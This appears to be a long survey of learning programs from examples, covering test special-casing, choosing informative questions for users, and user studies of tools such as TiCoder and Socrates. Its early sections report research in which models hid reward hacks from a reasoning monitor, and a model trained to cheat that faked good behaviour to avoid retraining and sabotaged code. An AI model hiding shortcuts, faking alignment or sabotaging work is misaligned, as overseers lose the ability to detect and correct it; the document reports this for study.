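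Of these three remedies, only the renaming check has been tested by counting shortcuts with and without it. The evidence for hidden tests and for tests built from faulty programs is better benchmark scores, which could rise for reasons unrelated to special-casing. The three methods block different wrong programs, so developers can combine them, for instance by hiding a set of tests that includes both near-misses and renamed inputs.

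### Penalising what the model writes about its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes that reasoning openly mentions a shortcut. A small Google training run suggests that penalising such passages to discourage special-casing can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

Google analysed an existing training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

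If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A likely explanation is that the model lost reward for discussing a shortcut but not for taking it silently. A general solution would also avoid losing reward, but a model seldom finds one on a hard task.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. It is less clear whether that pressure also caused the 26% rise, since training against an imperfect checker can increase shortcuts by itself. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

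Developers who want to use reasoning to detect special-casing therefore have to keep it informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found that reasoning can become misleading even without any pressure on it. They tried adding a reward for reasoning that helps predict the model's final answer. One of their environments rewarded the model for passing two visible tests and used a third, hidden test to detect programs that worked only on those two. They report that the extra reward prevented misleading reasoning and reduced reward hacking across their environments.

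### From passing tests to other misbehaviour

A model that learns to special-case tests might learn only that, or it might become less trustworthy in general. MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that the effects can spread widely. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through specially written documents or in its prompt, then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic used for its own models.

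The model learned to cheat on the tasks, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and fake good behaviour in ways that could protect it from further training. When the researchers used it as a coding agent, it tried to sabotage work, including the code for their paper. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style evaluations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

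The result is more worrying than one from an artificial game because the training tasks were real. But the researchers told the model how to cheat, so the experiment can't show how often the same thing happens when a model discovers special-casing by itself. It also doesn't show that a model which hard-codes two expected outputs after an hour of failed debugging will go on to sabotage anything.

Reinforcement learning may matter less for some models. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most of the safety-related properties it examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and from supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning appeared to contribute little. The team had not expected this, and it cautioned against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini.

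## Choosing the input whose answer settles most

With a ranking, a prior or a training reward, a learner chooses among consistent programs using only the tests the user supplied. If it can obtain one more output, it can instead pick an input on which the remaining programs disagree and ask an *oracle* for the output. The oracle can be the user, an existing program or an automatic checker. Most of the work below assumes that the oracle is always right, but whether people can answer such questions well is a separate problem.

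The basic procedure is a loop built on *distinguishing inputs*, on which two consistent programs give different outputs:

1. Find two consistent programs that disagree on some input.
2. Ask the oracle for the correct output on that input.
3. Discard every program that gives a different output.
4. Repeat until no two remaining programs disagree anywhere.

Each round removes at least one program, because two different outputs can't both be correct. For example, after the tests f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 9, x² returns 1 on input 1 and the lookup table returns 0. If the oracle answers 1, that rules out the table. It also rules out 5x − 6, which returns −1, although the learner didn't choose the input to test that program.

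### Letting a solver find the input

In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (2010), Jha, Gulwani and colleagues used this procedure to build loop-free programs from a library of components. One application was working out what deliberately obscured malware does. The malware itself is the oracle, since an analyst can run it on any input and record the output.

*Sciduction* (2012) describes the steps. The learner starts with one or more random inputs and their outputs. It writes a logical formula whose solutions are the combinations of components that fit every example, and passes it to an SMT solver, a tool that finds solutions to such formulas. It then uses the solver to look for a second program that also fits, and an input on which the two programs differ. If no such program exists, the learner returns the first. Otherwise it queries the oracle on the new input and starts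 another round.

One of the test programs hid a multiplication by 45 behind a loop and several switching flags. It took less than half a second to recover a four-line version, which computes 4y + y = 5y and then 8 × 5y + 5y = 45y. Obscuring a program makes its code harder to read but doesn't change its outputs, so the number of queries depends on what the program computes rather than how well it is disguised.

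The solver may return any distinguishing input, and some are much more useful than others. A teacher who knew the intended program could choose the best ones. The *teaching dimension* of a set of programs is the smallest number of examples that always lets such a teacher single out the intended one. It is 1 for x², 5x − 6 and the lookup table, because f(4) identifies the correct one. *Sciduction* interprets the small number of rounds in the malware experiments as a sign that those problems had small teaching dimensions. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) lists the teaching dimension of program classes in general as an open problem.

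### Guarding against the least helpful answer

A learner doesn't know the intended program, so it has to judge a question by the answers it might get. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice of question can matter. In its example, nine programs take two numbers, x and y. Three always return 0, x and y respectively, and the other six use a comparison to choose between x and y. If the user wants the smaller number, the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) are enough to identify that program. But a learner that asks only about (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and so on will never finish, because the smaller number is 0 every time and the program that always returns 0 keeps fitting.

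Earlier interactive systems picked a distinguishing input at random. Ji and colleagues instead adapted a rule called *minimax branch*. For each possible input, it groups the remaining programs by their output and adds up the probability in each group. It chooses the input whose most probable group has the lowest total. With nine equally likely programs, (−1, 1) is a good first question. Four programs return −1, four return 1 and one returns 0, so every answer removes at least five.

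This rule looks only one question ahead. Finding the plan with the lowest average number of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. Even the one-step rule is too slow to apply directly, because one string task in the study allowed about 10⁹¹ programs. The study's SampleSy system therefore applies the rule to a small random sample of the remaining programs, and draws more samples while the user considers the current question.

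A second system, EpsSy, asks fewer questions but has a small risk of error. It keeps one program as its best guess and gives priority to questions for which at least half of the other sampled programs give a different answer. A wrong guess passes such a question roughly half the time, so the chance that it passes five is about 3%. EpsSy returns a guess that has passed five, and stops early if nearly all the sampled programs behave alike. The table gives the average number of questions.

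| Method | 16 program-repair tasks | 150 string tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing input | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| SampleSy | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| EpsSy | 6.5 | 2.9 |

EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.6% of runs. The reduction in questions was much larger on the repair tasks, where choosing inputs at random left more room for improvement. SampleSy also worked well with rough approximations. With at most 20 sampled programs, it needed only 3.6% more questions on the repair tasks than with up to 5,000. When it treated all programs as equally likely, its average on those tasks rose to 9.9 questions, still below the 13.0 for random questions. These tests used a simulated user that never made a mistake.

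### Expected information gain

Minimax branch depends only on the largest group. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, independently worked on the same problem and chose a rule that accounts for every possible answer. The rule uses *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the candidate programs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. A question's *expected information gain* is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it is answered.

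Suppose that x² has probability 1/2, and 5x − 6 and the lookup table have 1/4 each. The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the learner asks for f(0), there are two possible answers:

- With probability 1/4 the answer is −6, which leaves only 5x − 6 and an entropy of 0.
- With probability 3/4 the answer is 0, which leaves x² at 2/3 and the table at 1/3, with an entropy of 0.92 bits.

The average entropy afterwards is ¾ × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.81 bits. Asking for f(1) gains the full 1.5 bits, because each program gives a different output and any answer leaves only one program.

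| Question | x² | 5x − 6 | Lookup table | Expected gain | Largest share an answer can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(0) | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0.81 bits | 3/4 |
| f(1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 bits | 1/2 |
| f(2) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 bits | 1 |
| f(4) | 16 | 14 | 0 | 1.5 bits | 1/2 |

The expected gain equals the entropy of the answer, so calculating it for f(0) requires only the probabilities of the two possible answers, 3/4 for 0 and 1/4 for −6. This works because each program always gives the same output for the same input, so the only uncertainty about the answer comes from not knowing the program. Tiwari and colleagues say informally that the learner should ask the question it knows least about.

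Minimax branch would also choose f(1) or f(4) here, but the two rules can disagree. For example, one question might have two equally likely answers, and another might have four, with probabilities of 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%. Minimax branch selects the two-answer question because it leaves at most 50% of the probability, rather than 55%, while expected information gain selects the four-answer question because it yields 1.71 bits on average, rather than 1.

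Tiwari and colleagues applied their rule to tables of text, where each possible question is a row of the user's data. A single example can leave 10²⁰ programs, too many to weigh, so their system takes some of the top-ranked programs and some random ones, and gives slightly more probability to those with a higher rank. Real tables can also have tens of thousands of rows, so the system groups similar rows and considers a few from each group.

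The comparison used 791 tasks. In the baseline, a simulated user found and corrected the first row that the current program got wrong. The table shows how often the user had to find an error without help, and how often the system queried a row that its program already handled correctly.

| Rows the system could ask about | Errors the user had to find | Unneeded questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 4,840 | 0 |
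| All rows, or a random sample of a large table | 3 | 5,082 |
| A few rows from each group with similar outputs | 193 | 276 |

When the system could ask about almost any row, it usually found one on which some unlikely program disagreed, so it kept asking long after it had the right program. Choosing from groups removed most of those questions but missed more errors. The user only has to confirm the row when a question is unneeded, but has to search the table to find a missed error. But a system that keeps asking about correct rows will annoy people and lose their trust. With grouping by output, 409 tasks finished within one round, compared with 11 for the baseline.

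### A language model as the source of candidates

These systems all searched restricted languages. Chan and Cotterell extended the method to Python by using a language model to propose programs and estimate how likely each one is.

1. A language model reads some examples and writes inputs of the kind that the user's program will probably face. The learner keeps 64 of them and asks only about these.
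2. A language model writes 64 programs meant to fit the examples. The learner drops those that don't.
3. The learner groups the remaining programs by their outputs on the 64 inputs and adds up their weights to get each group's probability.
4. It asks the oracle about the input with the highest expected information gain, then removes the groups that predicted a different answer.
5. If too few useful programs remain, the model writes new ones with all the answers so far in its prompt.
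6. As soon as one group has more than half of the total probability, the learner stops and returns a program from that group.

Step 5 needs a correction because adding examples to the prompt changes how likely the model is to write each program. To keep the original prior throughout, the learner multiplies a new program's weight by the program's probability under the original prompt and divides by its probability under the new one.

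Under this stopping rule, the prior strongly affects when the learner stops asking. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, no group has more than half, so the learner asks for the value of f at 1, 4 or another input that separates all three. With the 60%, 30% and 10% from the first section's example, it would return x² without asking anything.

### How many questions it takes

Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions. The limit depends on the minimum information an answer can give, which is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability of the most likely answer. This minimum is 1 bit for f(1), whose most likely answer has probability 1/2, and 0.42 bits for f(0), whose most likely answer has probability 3/4.

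Suppose that every answer carries at least γ bits and that the intended program's group starts with a probability p of at most 1/2. The number of questions is then at most

⌊log₂(1/(2p)) / γ⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The reasoning is short. Each correct answer multiplies the intended group's probability by at least 2^γ, and the learner stops once any group passes one half. If p is 1/64 and γ is 1, five answers bring the group to at least 1/2 and a sixth takes it past, so six questions are enough. If the answers guarantee only as much as f(0) does, the limit rises to 13.

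This limit applies to any way of choosing among the 64 inputs, though a poor choice lowers γ. A second theorem covers the rule of always choosing the input with the highest expected gain. If the intended program is drawn at random from the prior, the average number of questions is at most the starting entropy divided by γ.

Random testing needs far more answers. To have a 95% chance of catching a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs, a user must supply the correct outputs for about 300 random inputs. The question-asking learner also has to compare programs on a sample of about that size, but it can do most of this by running them, and the oracle labels only the inputs the learner asks about. If the learner ends up with the intended group, the Occam bound limits how often the returned program is wrong on other inputs.

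The size of the comparison sample is a trade-off. If the sample contained only the input 0, x² and the lookup table would fall into the same group, and no question could separate them. A larger sample splits programs into finer groups, so each group starts with less probability and may take more questions to confirm. Chan and Cotterell varied the sample from 2 to 256 inputs with three models. As the sample grew, the learner settled on the intended group less often, but when it did, the returned program was more likely to be correct.

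Answers don't change the relative probabilities of the surviving groups, so the learner returns a wrong group exactly when some group with a higher prior than the intended one fits every answer it received. Suppose the user wants the lookup table and the learner asks for f(0). The answer, 0, removes 5x − 6 and raises the probability of x² to 2/3, so the learner stops and returns x². Asking for f(1) would have avoided the mistake.

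### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell compared the algorithm with CodeARC's standard procedure, in which the model chooses its own queries and can submit two programs for checking. If a check fails, the model receives a counterexample, an input on which its program is wrong. The new algorithm had no checks before its final answer. The comparison used all 1,114 functions, with the names hidden. Each method could see at most 30 examples, including those supplied at the start.

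Earlier work gave some evidence that models struggle to choose good queries. Wei and colleagues, who built CodeARC, trained a small Llama model to imitate GPT-4o's queries and reasoning. They had to show GPT-4o the hidden function first, because without it GPT-4o often couldn't produce useful queries or explanations. The training raised the small model's success rate by up to 31% in relative terms.

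The table shows the share of functions each model got right when it started with ten examples.

| Model | Model chooses its own queries | Chan and Cotterell's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |

Olmo3-7B gained the most, at 22 percentage points. The algorithm also usually needed fewer examples. When the algorithm started from one example, it gave Qwen2.5-7B 9.0 examples on average instead of 19.5.

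Ministral-8B was less accurate under the algorithm, and the drop was larger when it started from one example, from 23.9% to 17.0%. Its accuracy under the algorithm also varied by 18 points depending on the prompt and the amount of randomness in sampling, more than any other model's. Poor candidate programs may therefore explain part of the drop. The standard procedure's two chances to get a counterexample may explain some of the rest.

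These small models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would probably propose better candidates, but it might also choose good queries without help, so the gain could be larger or smaller.

Asking questions improved accuracy, but the choice of questions made little difference to it. The learner got 14% to 22% of functions right when it returned the largest group without asking any questions, compared with 17% to 34% when it asked the most informative ones, those with the highest expected gain. These questions guaranteed 0.70 to 0.99 bits each, depending on the model, while random ones guaranteed 0.34 to 0.52. Yet four ways of choosing questions came within about six points of one another in accuracy for every model, and for Qwen2.5-32B random questions scored slightly higher than the most informative ones. The more informative questions did save about one example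 per run.

The main obstacle was the prior. Between 34% and 63% of runs that started from one example ended with the learner settling on a wrong program. The learner settles only when a group has more than half of the probability, so if the model's probabilities were accurate, most of the programs it settled on would be correct. The reported shares imply that only 28% to 48% were. Overconfidence may not explain the whole shortfall, because some of the wrong programs may have matched the intended one on all 64 inputs and failed elsewhere. But the shortfall is consistent with the overconfidence that Chan and Cotterell measured directly in all six models.

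Overconfidence makes the learner stop too soon. Runs that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one supplied, so the learner typically asked one or two questions when it could have asked 29. A stricter stopping rule would make it ask more, but a model that gives a wrong group 99% of the probability would still meet most thresholds. Chan and Cotterell note that CodeARC's functions may not be typical of the programs people would ask for, and that the probabilities might be more accurate for such programs.

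The method also reduces the oracle's work by using more computation. It made 32 to 78 language model calls per problem, compared with 5 to 10 for the standard procedure. It also needs the probability of each program's text, which companies selling access to closed models may not provide.

### When the intended program is not among the candidates

A question can only separate programs the learner is already considering. *Sciduction* states this limit for the malware method. The learner is guaranteed to return a correct program if the component library can express the hidden program. Otherwise, it may report that nothing fits, or return a wrong program that agrees with every answer so far.

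Suppose that the user wants x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), while the candidates are still x², 5x − 6 and the lookup table. The intended program passes both original tests, and what happens next depends on the question:

| Question | Correct answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| f(0) | −6 | 5x − 6 |
| f(1) | 1 | x² |
| f(4) | 22 | None |

After f(0) or f(1), one candidate remains and the loop ends with a wrong program. Only f(4) reveals that the intended program is not among the candidates. But f(1) and f(4) have the same expected gain of 1.5 bits, because the calculation includes only answers that some candidate predicts.

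Sometimes the most useful question has no expected gain. In an example from Tiwari and colleagues, a user turns "12 in" into "12", and the column also contains "30 cm". Most programs that fit the example handle both units the same way, so comparing their outputs gives no reason to ask about "30 cm", even though the user might well want centimetres handled differently. Grouping the rows by form puts "30 cm" in its own group, and the researchers argue that the system should ask about it for that reason.

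Unlike a fixed library, a code model can write new candidates when the old ones fail, but it may be unable to write the right one. In 13% to 49% of Chan and Cotterell's runs that started from one example, none of the model's programs fitted the oracle's answers. Sampling more programs helped, and on 100 problems accuracy was still rising at 256 programs, four times the number in the main experiments.

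The loop can also discard the intended program after finding it. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied programs that contain a neural network, such as one that reads handwriting. In their example, a user wants to count the amounts above 5 in a handwritten list of 3, 0, 6 and 7. The user gives the correct count, 2. But the network misreads the 0 as an 8, so the intended program returns 3 and the learner discards it.

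Their tool, SmartLabel, keeps every reading that the network rates as plausible, such as "0 or 8" for the second digit. The intended program could then return 2 or 3, and it survives because 2 is one of them. Many wrong programs survive too. To remove them, the tool prompts the user for another output or for the correct reading of a single digit, choosing the question that removes the most programs in the worst case. On 112 tasks, SmartLabel found the intended program 98% of the time, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions. Earlier methods, which relied on the network's first reading, managed at most 65%.

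## Questions that users can answer

Unlike a simulated user, which instantly works out the correct output for any input, a person may give a wrong answer, or no answer, to the question that best separates the remaining programs.

Some informative inputs are unnatural, and users would struggle to work out the correct output for them. A solver searching for an input that separates x² from 5x − 6 can return 48,611 as easily as 4, but few people can square 48,611 in their heads. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the example of asking a user for the 100th prime number.

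Other inputs are natural but take a lot of work to label. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Alice, who wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. A crowded photo tests the candidate programs well because the people in it differ in hair colour, expression and position, but Alice would have to label every face.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* that the question with the highest information gain lists every remaining program and asks which one is right. With 64 equally likely programs, the answer carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the most possible, but the user has to examine all 64. They therefore score a question by its expected information gain minus a penalty for the effort of getting an answer.

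### Users who have not decided

When a learner is uncertain about something, the user may or may not know the answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues distinguish a task's ambiguity from a model's uncertainty, because a model can also be uncertain about a clear task that is too hard for it.

Neither category covers a user who has never made up their mind. Suppose someone asks a code model to remove duplicates from a list of names:

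| Source of the doubt | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The request says to keep the order, but half of the model's programs sort the names | Rereading the request |
| The request | The user wants to keep the order but didn't say so | Asking |
| The user | The user has never considered whether "Ann" and "ANN" are duplicates | Showing such pairs from the user's own list, with the result of each choice |

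Undecided users have to make a decision when the learner asks them a question, and a hurried answer can do harm because the learner discards every program that contradicts it. TiCoder, the system that Fakhoury and colleagues tested, lets users answer "undefined" when an input makes no sense, such as a negative number for a square root function. That answer removes no programs. Someone still has to decide what the program should do with the input if it might occur, but if it never will, the learner can pick any of the programs that differ only on that input.

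People often decide what they want once they see concrete cases. *ValiAssist* tested this with 16 instructors who were checking AI-written feedback on students' programs. Its tool inferred rules from the instructors' edits, in the form "when the submission does this, change the feedback like that", and showed where each rule applied. The resulting feedback met 91% of the instructors' criteria, compared with 57% when they wrote the rules in ordinary language. The instructors kept revising their rules as they saw new submissions. Some of those revisions probably corrected rules the tool had inferred wrongly, so we can't tell from the logs how often the instructors changed their minds.

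### What each form of question demands

The same doubt can lead to quite different questions. Suppose the user wants the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list, but some candidate programs start counting at the list's first item.

| Form | Question | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supply an output | What should the program return for [1, 2, 4, 6]? | Work out the answer |
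| Confirm an output | Should it return 0 for [1, 2, 4, 6]? | Check a proposed answer |
| Choose a behaviour | If 0 is missing, should it return 0 or the first gap after the smallest item? | Understand a general description |
| Mark part of a program | Is the step that starts counting at the first item right? | Understand one step |
| Read code | Which of these five programs is right? | Understand every program |

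Easier questions often yield less information. In the earlier example, with x² at probability 1/2 and the other two programs at 1/4 each, asking for f(1) gained 1.5 bits. Asking "Is f(1) equal to 1?" gains 1 bit, and asking "Is f(1) equal to 0?" gains 0.81. A learner that asks yes-or-no questions may therefore need more of them, though the user may answer each one more reliably.

### Answering questions or browsing programs

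*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways to help people extract data from text files. Users highlighted a few examples in a tool called FlashProg, which learned a program that highlighted the rest.

With *program navigation*, users could read the program in English and replace any part with one of up to five alternatives. With *conversational clarification*, the tool ran several programs consistent with the examples on the user's file, found the first place where their results differed, and asked the user which text to highlight. It then used each answer as a new example. For a list of authors, it might ask whether to select "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or neither.

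The main analysis covered 29 people, all but one with programming experience. They extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment, using a different version of the tool for each file. One version had only highlighting, and each of the others added one of the two aids. The researchers counted errors at places they had chosen beforehand as easy to get wrong.

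People made fewer errors with clarification than with highlighting alone (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with program navigation, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06). The paper calls both reductions significant, although the second misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither aid significantly changed completion time. The tool needed at most five rounds of questions for any one type of data.

When clarification was available, 93% of participants used it, but only 45% opened the program viewer. One experienced programmer understood the program but couldn't see how to change it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that clarification was more popular because it pointed out possible mistakes, whereas people using the viewer had to find mistakes themselves.

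Clarification made people somewhat more confident in their results (p = 0.07), but no more willing to trust the program on other files. That seems reasonable, since the questions covered only disagreements in the current file.

### Marking parts of a program

Programmers can comment on code directly, which sometimes saves them from inventing an example. Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017), in *Programming Not Only by Example*, describe a developer who wants a program that finds the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string. The first example happens to end with the right pair, so the system proposes a program that returns the last two letters. The developer can add an example where the right pair comes first, or mark "take the last two letters" as a step no program should contain.

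Users can also use marks to express preferences that they can't express through examples. Reversing a list twice leaves it unchanged, so no example can distinguish a program that does this from the same program without the two reversals. A spreadsheet user has no reason to care about the difference, but a programmer who maintains the code might.

The study recruited 32 developers, three quarters of whom were new to Scala, the language it used. One group could give only examples, another could only mark parts to keep or remove, and a third could do both. The three tasks were to build a histogram, count the non-empty lines in a text and find the most frequent word. The ranges below cover all three tasks.

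| Feedback allowed | Median time per round | Average number of rounds | Sessions that ended with a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 71–168 seconds | 2.5–4.5 | 28 of 33 |
| Marks only | 50–61 seconds | 10.5–22.1 | 18 of 27 |
| Both | 54–96 seconds | 8.8–8.9 | 24 of 32 |

Marking was quicker per round but took many more rounds, and total time did not differ significantly between the groups. Developers who could only mark parts succeeded least often. Peleg and colleagues suggest that these developers found it harder to judge programs because they could see each program run on only one example, while the others could add more examples.

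Developers who had both options chose marks about two thirds of the time. Those limited to examples complained about useless steps that kept coming back, and 10 of their 11 histogram sessions ended with a program that worked but contained an unnecessary step. Developers therefore had a practical reason to prefer marks, although nothing in the study suggests that marks made their programs more accurate.

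### Choosing among behaviours

Barnaby and colleagues, several of whom also worked on SmartLabel, built a tool called Socrates that asks multiple-choice questions. In Alice's example photo, her face is the only one left unblurred. She is blonde, smiling and furthest left, so at least four programs fit. Socrates describes an imaginary photo of three people:

- Alice, who is blonde and smiling but not furthest left
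- Person X, who is smiling and furthest left but not blonde
- Person Y, who is blonde but neither smiling nor furthest left

It then asks whose faces should stay unblurred. Each answer corresponds to one of the four programs:

| Program leaves unblurred | Answer |
|---|---|
| Alice | Only Alice |
| Anyone smiling | Alice and Person X |
| Anyone blonde | Alice and Person Y |
| Whoever is furthest left | None of the above |

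Alice can answer without labelling any faces, and the system doesn't have to find or generate such a photo. In other tasks, a choice can describe a whole class of inputs. For example, a user could choose whether a table with several rows per user should produce one row per user or keep them all.

The ideal question in this approach maximises

(1 − largest share of programs that any answer leaves) − λ × complexity,

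where complexity counts the conditions in the question and its answers, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. The first part is the minimax branch rule from the previous section. With four equally weighted programs, each answer above leaves a quarter of them, so the first part is 3/4. To keep the calculation manageable, Socrates chooses the situation first and then groups the programs into at most four answers.

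The researchers tested the questions on 18 computer science students. Each student answered multiple-choice questions on some tasks and on others supplied outputs for inputs that SampleSy or SmartLabel chose.

| Task | Multiple choice: correct | Multiple choice: time | Supplying outputs: correct | Supplying outputs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging tables | 93.8% | 61 s | 86.7% | 99 s |
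| Restructuring nested data | 77.8% | 60 s | 54.1% | 71 s |
| Editing images | 88.2% | 46 s | 57.9% | 39 s |
| Searching images | 92.3% | 26 s | 57.8% | 21 s |
| All tasks | 88.5% | 48 s | 64.1% | 56 s |

The overall difference in accuracy was significant, but the difference in time was significant only for tables, where students had to type a whole table to supply an output. They often overlooked or misidentified objects in images.

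In a separate test with a simulated user who always answered correctly, Socrates found the intended program in all 157 tasks. SampleSy found it in 77.5% of the table and nested-data tasks, and SmartLabel in 85.5% of the image tasks. Those two tools ask only about inputs from a fixed collection, so they can stop while the remaining programs still differ on other inputs. The candidate programs always included the intended one, which made the test easier for all the tools.

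Real users would get less from Socrates than that perfect score suggests. It needed about four to six questions per task on average. If errors are independent and any error eliminates the intended program, users who answer each question correctly 88.5% of the time would still have the intended program after four questions about 61% of the time. At 64.1% accuracy per question, the figure is 17%. Errors probably cluster in certain people and questions, which would raise both figures. Even so, a system that asks several questions should let users go back and change an answer.

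### Asking users to confirm a test

TiCoder applies yes-or-no questions to code generation. It samples programs and tests from a language model and runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that comes closest to splitting the programs evenly between passing and failing, and asks whether its expected output is right. *Intent Formalization* (2026) illustrates this with a request for the elements that two lists share. The user rejects one proposed test, which establishes that the result shouldn't contain repeats.

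Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method with 15 programmers, nine from academia and six from industry. In each of three tasks, participants had to decide which, if any, of five AI-written programs was correct. In one task, they read the programs without TiCoder's help. In another, they first judged two proposed tests, and in the third, they first supplied the outputs for two inputs. In the last two tasks, their answers ruled out some of the programs, and they examined the rest.

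| Help before choosing a program | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| Judging two proposed tests | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| Supplying two outputs | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

The only statistically significant difference in correctness was between 40% and 84%. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load, but neither significantly changed the time taken.

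One task used the list [1, 2, 4, 6] from the table of question forms. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3, apparently forgetting that counting starts at 0. Fakhoury and colleagues caution, though, that people might have accepted 3 if TiCoder had suggested it. In another task, however, participants correctly rejected both proposed tests, so they weren't agreeing with everything.

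Users have to reject quite a few proposed tests. In an earlier evaluation, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first proposed test matched the intended program for 61% of problems in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and 73% in HumanEval. Reaching a matching test took an average of 1.7 questions in MBPP and 1.5 in HumanEval.

To measure the effect on more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues simulated a user who always answered correctly. The table shows how often TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct on MBPP. In the last two columns, the user also supplied the right output after rejecting a test.

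| Model | No questions | 1 yes/no | 5 yes/no | 1 with correction | 5 with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9% | 28.6% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 66.6% |

For GPT-4-32k, most of the gain came from the first question. Further questions could add little, because only 87.4% of problems had a correct program among the model's 100 samples. The small CodeGen-6B gained much more from further questions. Some of the gain from the first question may come from TiCoder's ranking rather than the user's answer, since TiCoder also ranks programs by how many of the generated tests they pass, and the figure for no questions doesn't include this ranking.

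Kobalczyk and colleagues compared questions that a model writes directly with questions selected using sampled programs. In the second method, the model writes several programs and five possible questions, and the system asks the question with the highest expected information gain. On 48 programming problems, with four questions each and a simulated user who always answered correctly, the selected questions led to more accurate programs than the directly written ones.

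Asking the user for an output helped more than asking them to confirm a test, as the theory predicts, but the simulated user could do both equally easily. The experiments also assumed that every question took the same effort to answer, so effort never affected which question the system asked. Selecting questions helped less with more capable models, and all the models tested are now old.

In another experiment, a model had to guess an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It did better when it treated the animals it had sampled as equally likely than when it weighted them by its own probabilities. This fits the earlier evidence that models' probabilities are a poor guide to what users want.

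### When to ask and when to guess

Every question interrupts the user, and every guess may be wrong. A simple rule is to ask when

probability that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting to keep a list's original order, and a wrong guess would take the user 10 minutes to find and fix. Guessing would then lose the user an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes, so a question that takes less than a minute seems worthwhile. If the probability were 95% and well founded, the average loss would be half a minute, and the model should usually go ahead without asking.

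The rule assumes the user will answer correctly. To allow for mistakes, the learner can compare the total expected loss of each option. The table applies the accuracy and answering times from Barnaby and colleagues' study to this invented example, assuming the learner always follows the answer.

| Option | Time to answer | Chance of a wrong program | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 | 40% | 4.0 minutes |
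| Ask a multiple-choice question | 0.8 minutes | 11.5% | 2.0 minutes |
| Ask the user to supply an output | 0.9 minutes | 35.9% | 4.5 minutes |

Here the multiple-choice question is worth asking, but asking for an output is worse than guessing. If a mistake wastes an hour, guessing loses 24 minutes on average and asking for an output loses about 22.5, so both questions are worth asking. An agent about to delete files should therefore ask about doubts that it could reasonably ignore when formatting a report.

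The rule also requires an accurate estimate of how likely the guess is to be wrong. If the model in this example assigned 99% probability to its reading when the true figure was 60%, it would calculate an expected loss of 6 seconds from guessing and never ask. Measuring disagreement among sampled programs doesn't solve this problem when all the samples share an unnoticed assumption.

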